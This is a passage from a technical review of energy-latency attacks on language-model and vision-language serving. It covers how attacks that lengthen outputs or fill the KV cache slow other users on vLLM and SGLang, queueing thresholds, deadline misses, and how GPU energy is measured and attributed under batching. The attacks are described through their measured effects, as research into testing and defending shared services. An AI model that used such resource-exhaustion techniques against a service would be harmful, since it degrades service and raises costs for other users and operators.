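Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, found a larger slowdown with some memory still free. They studied agents, which are language models that call external tools, and made a tool lead the agent through a long series of wordy calls. Each query produced 57,000 to 90,000 output tokens on average, depending on the model. They ran 25 queries at a time on a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, alongside a fixed set of ordinary requests, and measured how many tokens per second the ordinary requests received.

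Across six models and two collections of tasks, this throughput fell by 35 to 66%, although the KV cache was at most 74% full. If the number of running requests stays the same, halving throughput doubles the time per token. An older attack that lengthens a single response had much less effect, ranging from a 7% gain to a 20% loss. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how long each attack keeps the server busy. But the attacks also differed greatly in how many extra tokens they caused, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of duration from that of token count.

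### Other users when memory is full

When the KV cache is full, new requests have to wait even if the batch has open slots. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival, so if the next one needs more memory than is free, all those behind it wait too, even if they would fit. When running requests outgrow the memory, vLLM removes the one it admitted last. It must later rebuild that request's cache, which takes processing time from the other requests.

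In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary users. They compared attacks that only lengthen outputs with two versions of a new attack designed to keep the memory full. The table gives the mean TTFT of ordinary requests in seconds, with the P99 in brackets.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Full-memory attack, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 (0.27) | 1.80 (58) | 0.85 (12) | 11.1 (400) and 36.0 (409) |
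| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 (0.21) | 3.46 (37) | 10.6 (53) | 97.8 (168) and 104.5 (178) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 (0.14) | 1.07 (0.56) | 13.3 (221) | 5.3 (110) and 16.1 (284) |

The paper gives two ranges for these results. The abstract gives an increase in TTFT of 75 to 742 times relative to benign traffic. Both ends come from the first version of the attack, on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, and the increase on the third model was 68 times, which is below that range. The introduction gives an increase of 20 to 280 times relative to existing attacks. This range is hard to reconcile with the table if the comparison is with the strongest older attack on each model, because the increase is then 20 times on Qwen3-8B, 10 times on Gemma3-12B and 1.2 times on the DeepSeek model.

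The table also weakens the paper's claim that attacks on output length are largely ineffective against modern servers. LoopLLM added at most 5.7% to TTFT in the small test with 16 places, but in the table it multiplied mean TTFT by 12 on the same model. ExtendAttack, which draws out a model's reasoning, multiplied it by about 80 on Gemma3-12B. The cache probably never filled in the small test, but vLLM removed requests 1,104 times in the table's LoopLLM run. With Engorgio, it removed none on any of the three models, and mean TTFT stayed between 0.10 and 0.13 seconds. Whether the cache fills up therefore predicts the delay better than the kind of attack does.

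The result therefore depends on the set-up. When the ordinary traffic consisted of longer conversations, the increase on Qwen3-8B fell from 76 to 41 times. Spreading the model over eight GPUs left so much memory free that the attack no longer worked. SGLang, another program for serving language models, reserves memory for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so all its memory can be reserved while some is still unused. On SGLang, LoopLLM raised the mean TTFT for Gemma3-12B to 267 seconds, more than the 212 seconds under the new attack.

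The length of a test also matters if long requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, because the mean latency then depends mostly on when the researcher stops measuring. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sent ten attack requests a minute to an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs. Latency rose steadily over the first 40 requests. After about 80 requests, the GPUs ran out of memory and many requests failed.

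Li and colleagues don't describe a separate stream of ordinary requests in this test, so their curves show the state of the server rather than the experience of a particular user. In their introduction, they report up to 100 times the latency on a server with 16 Ascend accelerators and five attack requests a minute. But the experiments they describe later used the four consumer GPUs or eight Ascend accelerators, with ten requests a minute.

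The experiment on eight accelerators also included a scheduler that interrupts each request after a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and sends it to the back of the queue. New requests could then start promptly, but legitimate long answers took much longer to finish, a delay that time to first token (TTFT) does not measure.

### A shared queue without continuous batching

Ni and colleagues studied a simpler server. Four RTX 3090 GPUs each held a complete copy of the model and took requests from one first-in, first-out queue. The researchers switched continuous batching off and calculated the load as if each GPU worked on one request at a time. Ordinary requests alone kept the GPUs busy 80% of the time. They then added increasing numbers of attack requests. For each setting, they discarded the first 500 requests, measured the next 5,000 and repeated the run with three sets of random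 arrival times.

How many attack requests such a server can take follows from the lengths of the two kinds of request. If an attack request takes *A* times as long as an ordinary one and makes up a share *p* of all requests, the load is

0.8 × (1 + *A* × *p* / (1 − *p*))

The load reaches 1 when *A* × *p* / (1 − *p*) reaches 0.25. At that point, work arrives as fast as the GPUs can complete it, and at any higher load the queue keeps growing. The table applies this formula to the single-request latencies that Ni and colleagues measured on MS-COCO and compares the results with their reported thresholds, which they also calculated from average service times. The last column gives the P95 response time of ordinary requests at the largest share that the server could still handle, as a multiple of its value without an attack.

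| Model and attack | Latency of one request, ordinary → attacked | *A* | Calculated limit for *p* | Reported limit | P95 of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, Verbose Images | 4.61 → 10.88 s | 2.4 | 9.6% | 9–10% | 1.8× |
| Qwen2.5-VL, image and prompt | 4.61 → 24.03 s | 5.2 | 4.6% | 4–5% | 1.9× |
| BLIP-2, Verbose Images | 0.42 → 12.07 s | 29 | 0.86% | 0.75–1.00% | 37× |
| BLIP-2, image and prompt | 0.42 → 19.58 s | 47 | 0.53% | 0.50–0.75% | 56× |

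On ImageNet, the combined attack on image and prompt raised P95 latency 2.4 times for Qwen2.5-VL and 59 times for BLIP-2. The increase is larger for BLIP-2 because its ordinary requests are so short. When attack requests occupy all four GPUs, a BLIP-2 user can wait many seconds for a caption that normally takes less than half a second. For a Qwen2.5-VL user, the same wait is only a few times the normal latency. The P95 values for the two attacks on one model can't be compared directly because they apply to different shares of attack requests.

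The queue study's thresholds apply to services that process one request per GPU, not to a server that runs vLLM with its usual settings. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, attack requests made up more than half the traffic and hardly affected TTFT. That server used continuous batching, so a long request took one of 16 places on a GPU and left the other 15 available. In the queue study, a long request took a whole GPU, one of only four, on a server that was already 80% busy. The measures also differ, since Wang and colleagues' result is for TTFT and the queue study's is for the P95 of the whole response time.

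Once the share of attack requests passes the threshold, the latency multiplier has no stable value because the queue grows for as long as the overload lasts. In a second test, Ni and colleagues set the share for Qwen2.5-VL on MS-COCO to 5%, just above the threshold. The load was 1.04, and P95 end-to-end latency for ordinary users was 43 times its normal value. Limiting requests per user rejected 9% of the attack requests and reduced the load to 1.01 and the multiplier to 13. A test with more than 5,000 requests would have produced higher multipliers.

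### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

Many services consist of several stages, of which the attack slows only one. Gu and colleagues give a formula for the effect on the whole. Suppose that a request normally takes a time *T* and that the attacked stage accounts for a fraction *f* of it. If the attack makes this stage *A* times as long, the new total is

(1 − *f*) × *T* + *A* × *f* × *T*

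Dividing by *T* gives the multiplier for the whole request:

whole = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

The whole request slows down by a smaller factor than the stages under attack, because the other stages take the same time as before. If decoding normally takes half of the total time and the attack makes it ten times as long, the whole request takes 5.5 times as long. The formula for energy with the fixed overhead *k* has the same form, where *f* is the baseline output divided by the sum of *k* and the baseline output.

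According to Gu and colleagues, SlowTrack, an attack on the camera system of self-driving cars, made the object-tracking stage 454 times slower on average but the whole system only 28 times slower. The formula helps to explain this difference, since both figures fit if tracking normally takes about 6% of the total time.

If the service has a deadline *D*, the request misses it when the whole multiplier times *T* exceeds *D*. Solving for *A* gives the slowdown that the attack has to achieve:

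*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1) / *f*

For example, a service might have 5 seconds to describe a photograph and normally take 2 seconds, including 0.5 seconds of decoding. Then *f* is 0.25, *D*/*T* is 2.5, and the threshold is 1 + 1.5/0.25, or 7. An attack that makes decoding six times as long raises the total to 4.5 seconds, which is within the limit, while one that makes it eight times as long raises the total to 5.5 seconds, which is too late. If decoding took 1.6 of the 2 seconds, the threshold would drop to about 2.9.

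A smaller multiplier can therefore come with a worse outcome. Suppose the service is busy and every request first waits one second. The normal time is now 3 seconds, and an attack that makes decoding take six times as long raises it to 5.5 seconds. The multiplier for the whole request falls from 2.25 to 1.83, but the description now misses the deadline.

The formula assumes that the stages run one after another and that the attack changes nothing else. On a shared server, the attack can also lengthen the queue, and the effect on other users depends on how close the server is to its limit. Gu and colleagues cite GateDrain, an attack that increases how much work local devices send to a shared cloud service. It raised demand on the cloud 2.16-fold. When the service was near capacity, the P99 latency of ordinary users rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending only on the pattern in which requests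 arrived.

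## Measuring GPU energy

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a power sensor on the circuit board, which determines the current from the voltage across small resistors in the supply lines. Programs read the result through NVML or its command-line tool, nvidia-smi. The readings need no extra equipment, so most papers on energy-latency attacks rely on them. They work well for long, steady loads, but an ordinary caption can take less than half a second to generate. Its energy is the denominator of the inflation multiplier, so any error in measuring it also affects the multiplier.

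### Three ways to get joules

The simplest method is a single power reading. The program reads the power once, usually when generation ends, and multiplies it by the latency *L*:

*E* ≈ *P*<sub>end</sub> × *L*

With sampling, the program reads the power repeatedly during the request and adds up the area under the curve. For readings *P*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>n</sub> at times *t*<sub>0</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, the usual formula is

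*E* ≈ Σ ½ (*P*<sub>i−1</sub> + *P*<sub>i</sub>) × (*t*<sub>i</sub> − *t*<sub>i−1</sub>)

Some GPUs also keep a cumulative energy counter. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.device_get_total_energy_consumption*, a page of its programming documentation, defines the value as the energy in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded. The program reads the counter before and after the request:

*E* = (*C*<sub>end</sub> − *C*<sub>start</sub>) / 1,000

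To see how far the results can differ, suppose a GPU draws 50 watts when idle and 250 watts when working, and has been idle for a few seconds before each request. A benign request that takes 0.4 seconds then uses 100 joules and an attacked one that takes 8 seconds uses 2,000, so the true multiplier is 20. Suppose also that each power reading is an average over the preceding second, the default on many recent GPUs.

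When the short request ends, the GPU has spent 0.6 seconds of the preceding second idling and 0.4 seconds working, so the reading is 130 watts and the single-reading method gives 52 joules. Sampling gives even less, because the readings climb from 50 to 130 watts during the request and average only 90. When the long request ends, the reading is correct at 250 watts. Sampling still misses 100 joules in the first second, but that is only 5% of the total.

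The counter doesn't have this problem, but its value can be slightly out of date. If it updates every 100 milliseconds, the difference between two readings can include up to 5 joules of idle energy from before the request and miss up to 25 joules from the end of the request.

| Method | 0.4-second request | 8-second request | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 J | 2,000 J | 20 |
| Single reading × latency | 52 J | 2,000 J | 38 |
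| Sum over sampled power | 36 J | 1,900 J | 53 |
| Counter difference | 75–105 J | 1,975–2,005 J | 19–27 |

The two methods based on power readings inflate the multiplier by roughly a factor of two or more, because they underestimate the benign energy but get the attacked energy nearly right. The error depends on what the GPU was doing before the request. If benign requests follow each other without a pause, the GPU was doing similar work in the preceding second and the error almost disappears. If the program pauses to load the next image, the error is somewhere in between.

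Researchers have known about this kind of error since at least 2014, when Burtscher, Zecena and Zong reported in *Measuring GPU Power with the K20 Built-in Sensor* that doubling a GPU program's running time more than doubled its measured energy.

A single power reading at the end of a request can mislead even if it is instantaneous, because it doesn't capture power use earlier in the request. Suppose a short request takes 0.4 seconds and a long one takes 8. In both, image encoding and prefill take the first 0.1 seconds at 400 watts, and decode runs at 200 watts for the rest. The short request uses 100 joules and the long one 1,620, a multiplier of about 16. Multiplying the final reading of 200 watts by each duration gives estimates of 80 and 1,600 joules, a multiplier of 20.

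Repeating the short request reduces most of these errors. In the first example, 25 benign requests in a row take ten seconds and use 2,500 joules. Sampling gives 2,400 joules, or 96 per request, so the multiplier is 19.8.

### How the sensor behaves

The most thorough study of these sensors is *Part-Time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023). They tested over 70 GPUs from 12 hardware generations with a program that switches between heavy work and sleep at precisely controlled intervals. They compared this known pattern with the reported power to work out how often a reading changes and how much time it covers. They also measured the roughly 20 GPUs in their own laboratory with an external power meter, sampled 5,000 times a second.

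| GPU and reading | New value every | Time covered by each value |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default | 100 ms | 1 s |
| H100, instantaneous | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 3090 and 4090, default | 100 ms | 1 s |
| RTX 3090 and 4090, instantaneous | 100 ms | 100 ms |

The values for the RTX cards apply to drivers released after version 530 (spring 2023). Version 530 used a 100-millisecond average by default, so a driver update can change the measured energy even when the model and hardware stay the same.

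The one-second average in the example above therefore applies to the default readings of the H100 and the RTX cards. NVIDIA's documentation describes this average as the default for the A100's whole generation, but Yang and colleagues found that the A100 didn't use it with any driver they tried. The A100's readings are recent, but they cover only 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so the GPU's power during the other 75 doesn't affect them. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap. When Yang and colleagues ran the same 325-millisecond program several times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

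The gaps matter less for long outputs. Decode repeats nearly the same work for every token, so the 80 readings taken during an 8-second request should give a fair average. A 0.4-second caption gets only about four readings, which cover a tenth of a second in total and can miss the image encoding or prefill entirely.

NVIDIA states that the power sensor is accurate to ±5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error is proportional to the power and usually within 5%. For a GPU drawing 700 watts, that is up to 35 watts. The error varied between cards of the same model, but on each card the reported power was almost perfectly linear in the true power.

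This kind of error has little effect on a multiplier measured on one card. If the sensor reads 5% low at every power level, the energies measured for the normal and adversarial inputs are both 5% too low, and the error cancels in their ratio. It doesn't cancel when researchers compare joules from two laboratories. Timing errors don't cancel either, because they affect short requests much more than long ones.

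To reduce the errors, Yang and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
- On GPUs whose sensor has gaps, insert eight short delays between the runs, so that the readings fall on different parts of the program.
- Repeat the whole measurement four times, with a random pause before each.
- Discard the runs from the period when the reading is still rising, and shift the readings in time to match the work they describe.

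They tested the procedure on nine workloads, including image classification and language processing, and compared the results with the external meter. Running each workload once and using the reported numbers without correction gave an average error of 39%. The procedure reduced the error to 5%, nearly all of which was the individual card's scale error.

For an attack on a captioning model, the procedure mostly affects the baseline. An attacked request that takes eight seconds is already long enough to measure, but a benign one that takes 0.4 seconds has to run at least 13 times in a row.

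### Later checks and missing counters

Newer studies confirm that the choice of power reading and software affects the measured energy of a GPU. For *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) built an external meter that takes 20,000 measurements a second and compared it with NVML on an RTX 4000 Ada, using a test load that ran for about two seconds. NVML's instantaneous reading followed the external meter reasonably well but missed brief dips in power. They judged its averaged reading completely inadequate for measuring the load's energy. Power jumped to about 95 watts, then climbed to about 120 as the GPU raised its clock frequency. After the load ended, the card took more than a second to return to idle power.

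Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, found that nvidia-smi sometimes took far fewer readings than it should have. They trained 500 small image models on one GPU of a four-H100 server and connected a calibrated meter to the server's power supplies. For single epochs (passes through the training data), the energy from nvidia-smi had a correlation of only 0.64 with the meter. The program was supposed to take ten readings a second, but in 39% of the epochs it took ten or fewer in total, although an epoch lasted 11.8 seconds on average. In a follow-up with 20 models, the researchers read NVML directly from Python and the correlation rose to 0.99. Over a complete training run, both methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter, so the fault would be easy to miss in a test that used only long runs.

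The cumulative counter makes sampling unnecessary, but not every card has one. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, measured the energy of training runs on several GPUs and found the counter on a T4, an L4 and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. It was missing on an A40 and an RTX 3090. For the Blackwell card, nvidia-smi's list of available values wrongly indicated that there was no counter, and only a direct NVML call revealed it.

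A GPU's generation therefore does not reliably indicate whether it has an energy counter. OpenJarvis' *energy_nvidia*, the documentation of an energy monitor, describes the counter as available from the Volta generation of 2017 onwards, with sampling every 50 milliseconds as the fallback for older cards. Yet Fischetti found no counter on the RTX 3090, which is two generations newer than Volta. A measurement program should test for the counter when it starts and record which method it used. Fischetti's software records the method with every energy value and treats a zero as a failed measurement.

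Fischetti calls the counter exact for this purpose, but none of these studies checks it against an external meter. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Value from nvmlDeviceGetTotalEnergyConsumption seems to be off by a factor*, a user describes an idle GPU that reported drawing about 32 watts. That is 160 joules every five seconds, but the counter rose by only 70 to 100 joules. This is a single unexplained case on an idle card. A simple precaution is to run a steady load for a minute and compare the counter with the power readings summed over that time.

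### The energy figures for Verbose Images

Ni and colleagues describe their energy measurement unusually clearly. They run each input three times, take one NVML power reading at the end of each generation, and multiply the average reading by the average latency. They call the result an estimate and use it only to compare inputs measured in the same way. They choose the strongest version of each attack using this estimate, then measure that version again from scratch so that a chance high reading during the search doesn't enter the results.

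According to Ni and colleagues, Verbose Images used the same kind of reading. In the Verbose Images paper, Gao and colleagues write only that they used NVML, following Shumailov and colleagues. They don't give the number of readings or the formula, so confirming this would require checking their released code.

Readers can partly check the published numbers by dividing energy by latency, which gives the implied average power. The table shows the results for MS-COCO.

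| Images | BLIP, latency | BLIP, implied power | BLIP-2, latency | BLIP-2, implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.21 s | 45 W | 0.39 s | 41 W |
| Random noise | 0.17 s | 50 W | 0.43 s | 41 W |
| Sponge examples | 1.10 s | 67 W | 0.73 s | 41 W |
| NICGSlowDown | 2.84 s | 78 W | 3.78 s | 41 W |
| Verbose images | 5.13 s | 79 W | 7.97 s | 40 W |

Dividing energy by latency gives about 41 watts for BLIP-2, whichever images the model receives. InstructBLIP (51 watts) and MiniGPT-4 (32 watts) also have the same implied power with and without the attack. For these three models, the energy multiplier therefore adds almost no information beyond the latency multiplier.

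All these values are low for the A100 that Gao and colleagues used, which can draw up to 250 or 400 watts depending on the version, but they could still be correct. A model that writes one caption at a time leaves much of such a large GPU unused, and the GPU may also spend time waiting for the rest of the computer. MiniGPT-4 took about 206 milliseconds for each additional token and InstructBLIP only 42, even though their language models are the same size. Frequent waiting could explain why MiniGPT-4 also drew less power.

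Other results in the paper show that measured power varies with the workload. Creating one verbose image for BLIP-2 took 442 seconds and 67,231 joules, an average of 152 watts. With beam search, in which the model develops five candidate captions in parallel, BLIP-2's implied power under attack was 52 watts instead of 40.

We can't tell from the implied power which method the researchers used, because a single reading, sampling and the counter all give the same energy if the true power is steady. We also can't tell whether they subtracted the GPU's idle power, which could also explain the low values.

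The result for BLIP is harder to interpret, because its implied power rises with the length of the request. The GPU may have drawn less power during short captions, for example because its clock frequency had not yet risen, or the readings for short captions may include idle time. A pause between captions or a late reading could cause this. The one-second average probably didn't, since the A100 doesn't use it. BLIP-2's steady 41 watts don't rule out idle time, because if that model draws hardly more power than an idle GPU, including some idle time would not visibly change its result.

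The energy multiplier depends on which explanation is right. If BLIP really drew 79 watts during ordinary captions too, the baseline would be about 17 joules instead of 9.5, and the energy multiplier would fall from 43 to 24, the same as the latency multiplier. The spread of the energy measurements is another reason for caution, because differences in caption length can't account for it. The original captions had a mean length of 10 tokens with a standard deviation of 2, while their energy had a mean of 9.5 joules with a standard deviation of 7.

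Ni and colleagues' figures for BLIP-2 on an RTX 3090 show the opposite trend. The implied power is 160 watts for original images and 119 watts for both verbose images and their own combined attack on image and prompt. If they used the default reading, it covered a full second, but an original caption took only 0.42 seconds, so more than half of the reading came from before the request. A plausible explanation for the higher power is that this second included image encoding, and perhaps part of the previous run, whereas the reading after a long attacked output covered only decoding. An idle pause before the request would have lowered the reading for original images. The combined attack multiplies energy by 34 and latency by 47, and the difference in power accounts for the whole gap.

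The averaging period can't explain all such differences. For Qwen2.5-VL, every kind of request took more than four seconds, but the implied power was 205 watts for original images, 266 for verbose images and 227 for the combined attack. Random errors in single readings should largely average out over 1,000 images, so something systematic probably differed between these runs. The implied power was 30% higher for verbose images than for original ones, which raises their energy multiplier by the same percentage.

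### Idle power and the boundary of the measurement

A researcher who keeps the GPU's idle power in the result charges the request for all the electricity the GPU used while the request was running. Subtracting the idle power leaves only the additional electricity that the request caused. With *P*<sub>0</sub> for the idle power, and *P* and *L* for the average power and latency of each request, the multiplier after subtraction is

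[(*P*<sub>attack</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) × *L*<sub>attack</sub>] / [(*P*<sub>benign</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>) × *L*<sub>benign</sub>]

If both requests have the same average power, subtracting idle energy lowers both energies but doesn't change the multiplier. In the example with 50 watts idle and 250 watts active, the energies fall from 100 and 2,000 joules to 80 and 1,600, and the multiplier remains 20.

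If average power differs between benign and attacked runs, subtracting idle power can change the energy multiplier greatly. Suppose the figures for BLIP include an idle power of 35 watts. Subtracting it reduces the energy per caption from 9.5 to 2.2 joules for original inputs and from 407 to 227 joules for attacked ones, so the multiplier rises from 43 to 105. With an idle power of 40 watts, it would be about 180. When the benign power is this close to idle, a small error in the idle power has a large effect on the multiplier. For Ni and colleagues' combined attack on BLIP-2, which lowered the average power, subtracting an assumed idle power of 30 watts would reduce the multiplier from 34 to 32.

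An operator may care more about the energy used in a fixed period than about the energy per request. Suppose the GPU in the earlier example receives one request every ten seconds and idles the rest of the time. Over ten seconds, it uses 580 joules with the benign request and 2,100 with the attacked one, a multiplier of only 3.6. The attack adds the same 1,520 joules above idle whether energy is measured per request or over the full ten seconds.

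It is also unclear when to stop measuring a request, since a GPU can take more than a second to return to idle power. Suppose that this adds 50 joules to each request. The benign energy rises from 100 to 150 joules and the attacked energy from 2,000 to 2,050, so the multiplier drops from 20 to about 14. On a busy server, this extra energy largely disappears because the next request starts before the power can fall.

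Measuring the whole server also captures the processor, memory, fans and losses in the power supply. Fischetti compared server and GPU energy during a training run on a server with no other jobs. The server used 210.9 kilojoules and the active GPU used 54.5. Seven idle GPUs accounted for part of the difference. The run raised the server's power by 349 watts above idle and the GPU's by 270, so NVML doesn't measure about 80 watts of the increase. On another server, which Fischetti shared with other users, the reading for the whole machine was about 11 times the energy of the job because it included their work.

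Kocher and colleagues found that built-in sensors missed an even larger share of a server's power. When idle, their server with four H100s drew 783 watts more than the sensors in its processors, memory and GPUs reported.

If the rest of the server draws constant power, the energy it uses is proportional to latency. Fischetti points out that the whole server's energy ratio must then lie between the GPU's energy ratio and the latency ratio. The table applies this to BLIP. The idle power is an assumption, and the two values for the rest of the server come from the machines used by Fischetti and by Kocher and colleagues.

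| What the energy includes | Original image | Verbose image | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU above an idle power of 35 W | 2.2 J | 227 J | 105 |
| GPU, as reported | 9.5 J | 407 J | 43 |
| GPU and 80 W for the rest of the server | 26 J | 817 J | 31 |
| GPU and 783 W for the rest of the server | 174 J | 4,423 J | 25 |

The last row assigns the overhead of an entire four-GPU server to one request, which is reasonable only if nothing else is running on the server. If other requests share the server or are in the same batch on the GPU, the researcher has to decide how to divide the energy among them.

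A GPU's built-in power reading can include other components. On the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one package, Yang and colleagues found that the instantaneous reading covers both and probably the memory, while the averaged reading covers only the GPU. Switching between the two readings on this chip therefore changes which components are measured as well as the averaging period.

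Cooling and power distribution in the data centre are simpler to handle. Operators usually account for them with a constant factor, for which Kocher and colleagues cite an industry average of 1.58. This factor increases both energies by the same proportion, so the multiplier doesn't change.

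## How batching changes the energy of a long request

NVML reports the energy of a whole GPU, so it gives the energy of one request only when nothing else is running. Most papers on energy-latency attacks meet that condition by sending one input at a time, but commercial services run many requests together. In a batch, the extra tokens that an attack causes in a caption can add about a hundredth of the energy they would add if the request ran alone, or the same amount, depending on how the software forms its batches.

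### One reading of the weights for many tokens

Energy per token falls as a batch grows, because the requests share each reading of the model's weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured the effect with Qwen2.5-7B on an H100. They ran batches of different sizes with 512 input tokens per request and varied only the output length, so that any difference in energy came from the additional steps. A step used 2.66 joules with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256. The rise was nearly linear, so the two values give an approximate formula for a batch of *m* requests:

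energy per step ≈ 2.63 + 0.025 × *m* joules

energy per token ≈ 2.63 / *m* + 0.025 joules

The 2.63 joules go mostly into reading the weights. On each type of GPU, this shared part was nearly proportional to the size of the weights for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The formula gives 2.66 joules per token when a request runs alone, 0.35 in a batch of 8, 0.067 in a batch of 64 and 0.036 in a batch of 256. Most of the saving comes from the first few requests added to the batch.

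Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured a similar fall in joules per output token on one H100, using vLLM and school mathematics problems. The measurements include idle power.

| Model | Batch of 1 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Fall from 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.03 | 0.29 | 0.091 | 44-fold |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 47-fold |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.85 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 43-fold |
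| Qwen3-32B, compressed weights | 8.16 | 0.60 | 0.227 | 36-fold |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.67 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 32-fold |

Verma reports a 43- to 47-fold fall, which fits the first three models but not the last two. Compressed weights take less energy to read, so there is less energy to divide among the requests in a batch. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some blocks of its weights (the experts) for each token. Different requests need different experts, so a larger batch has to read more of them. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that when this model ran on two GPUs, the shared energy of a step rose from 2.5 joules with one request to 5.9 joules with eight. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose by only 4%.

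### Energy on a busy server

In a real service, the batch size depends on how many requests arrive. For *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) sent conversation prompts to Qwen3.8-27B at different rates. They ran the model in vLLM on two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs and measured the power draw of the whole server.

| Requests per second | Power of both GPUs | Output tokens per second | Server energy per token |
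|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 662 W | 401 | 2.96 J |
| 2 | 756 W | 595 | 2.13 J |
| 4 | 792 W | 1,158 | 1.15 J |
| 8 | 800 W | 1,449 | 0.94 J |
| 16 | 802 W | 1,494 | 0.92 J |

Between the lowest and highest load, GPU power rose by 21% and output by 273%, so energy per token fell by a factor of 3.2. This is a smaller drop than in Verma's results, but even the lowest load, one request per second, was enough to form a batch. The same server generated only about 48 tokens per second when it solved mathematics problems one at a time, so to generate 401 at the lowest load, it must have been processing about eight requests at once. The single mathematics problems used 29.8 joules per token, 32 times as much as conversation at the highest load.

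The starting batch size probably also explains why Chung and colleagues report that larger batches reduce energy per token by a factor of only 3 to 5. Their comparison of number formats starts at batches of 8, and the formula for Qwen2.5-7B gives a 5.3-fold reduction from 8 requests to 64.

Chung and colleagues measure energy per token at steady state. They keep a server supplied with requests, wait until the batch reaches its maximum size, and divide the energy used from then on by the number of tokens generated in that period. They applied this method to language models as part of a study of 46 models and 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. It gives a realistic average for a busy service and avoids the errors of timing a single short request. Yang and Armour (2026) use a similar method in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, discarding the first 10% and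 last 15% of each run.

Discarding the end of a run can remove part of an attack's measured effect, because the last requests to finish are usually the longest and run in an increasingly empty batch, where each token uses the most energy. A steady-state average also doesn't show which request caused the energy use.

### Where the saving ends

In the formula for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.025 joules of each token's energy isn't shared between requests, so batching can't reduce it. Above about 100 requests, this part is larger than each request's share of the energy for reading the weights, and adding more requests saves little energy. Luo, Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in batches with request lengths taken from a real conversation service. As the batch size increased from 16 to 256, the shared energy per request fell from 70.6 to 5.4 joules, while the energy for each request's own work stayed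 between 16.9 and 20.5 joules.

Memory often limits batch size sooner. Verma found that vLLM's KV cache could hold 245,088 tokens when serving Qwen3-14B on an 80 GB H100. That is enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each, but only 7 of 32,768. These request counts come from division rather than a load test, and real requests vary in length, but they show how quickly long outputs reduce the number of requests that can share a step.

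With Qwen 3 32B, Chung and colleagues could run 512 short conversations at once but only 128 long reasoning outputs, and each reasoning token used about twice as much energy. Yang and Armour let four reasoning models generate up to 128,000 tokens and compared the first 8,000 tokens of output with the last. Energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9. The number of requests running at once fell to 19–37% of its initial value, but GPU power stayed at 78–94%.

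An attack that fills the cache can therefore also raise the energy per token of ordinary requests, because fewer requests share each read of the model's weights. Images can also limit the batch size. In Chung and colleagues' tests of an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, the CPU couldn't prepare images fast enough to fill the batch, even though the GPU had memory to spare. On such a service, an estimate of energy per token based on text requests would be too low.

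### One long request among sixteen

When requests share a GPU, the energy of an attacked request depends on how the researcher divides the total. The following example uses round numbers close to those for Qwen2.5-7B and ignores the growth of the KV cache:

- Each decoding step uses 2.6 joules, however many requests take part.
- Each output token uses another 0.025 joules.
- Processing the input of a request uses 5 joules.
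- An ordinary request produces 50 tokens and an attacked one 500.

If each request runs alone, the ordinary one uses 136 joules and the attacked one 1,318. The energy multiplier is 9.7, close to the length multiplier of 10.

Now suppose a server with continuous batching has 16 places and always keeps them full. In 500 steps, it serves 160 ordinary requests and uses 2,300 joules, or 14.4 joules per request. If an attacked request takes one place, the server completes that request and 150 ordinary ones, and uses 2,255 joules.

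An equal share is this total divided by the 151 requests. A share by tokens is proportional to output, so the attacked request, which produced 500 of the 8,000 output tokens, gets that fraction of the energy. The marginal energy is the total with the request minus the total without it. If the attacked request's place had stayed empty, the server would have used 2,237.5 joules, so the request added 17.5 joules. By the same subtraction, an ordinary request adds 6.25 joules.

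| Method, continuous batching | Ordinary request | Attacked request | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 14.4 J | 14.9 J | 1.04 |
| Share by output tokens | 14.4 J | 141 J | 9.8 |
| Marginal energy, place otherwise empty | 6.25 J | 17.5 J | 2.8 |

The equal share hides the attack almost completely. The share by tokens gives nearly the same multiplier as the single-request test, but from energies about a tenth as large. The marginal multiplier is low because processing the input makes up more of the request's marginal energy. Processing the input takes 5 joules, which is the energy of generating about 2 tokens when a request runs alone, but 200 tokens when the energy of reading the weights is already attributed to other requests. In the fixed-plus-step model of energy, batching increases the fixed part relative to the energy of each additional token.

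On a busy service, ten ordinary requests would have used the attacked request's place in the batch. The server now has to handle them later, at 14.4 joules each. With this delayed work included, the attacked request adds 99 joules, or 6.9 times as much as an ordinary one.

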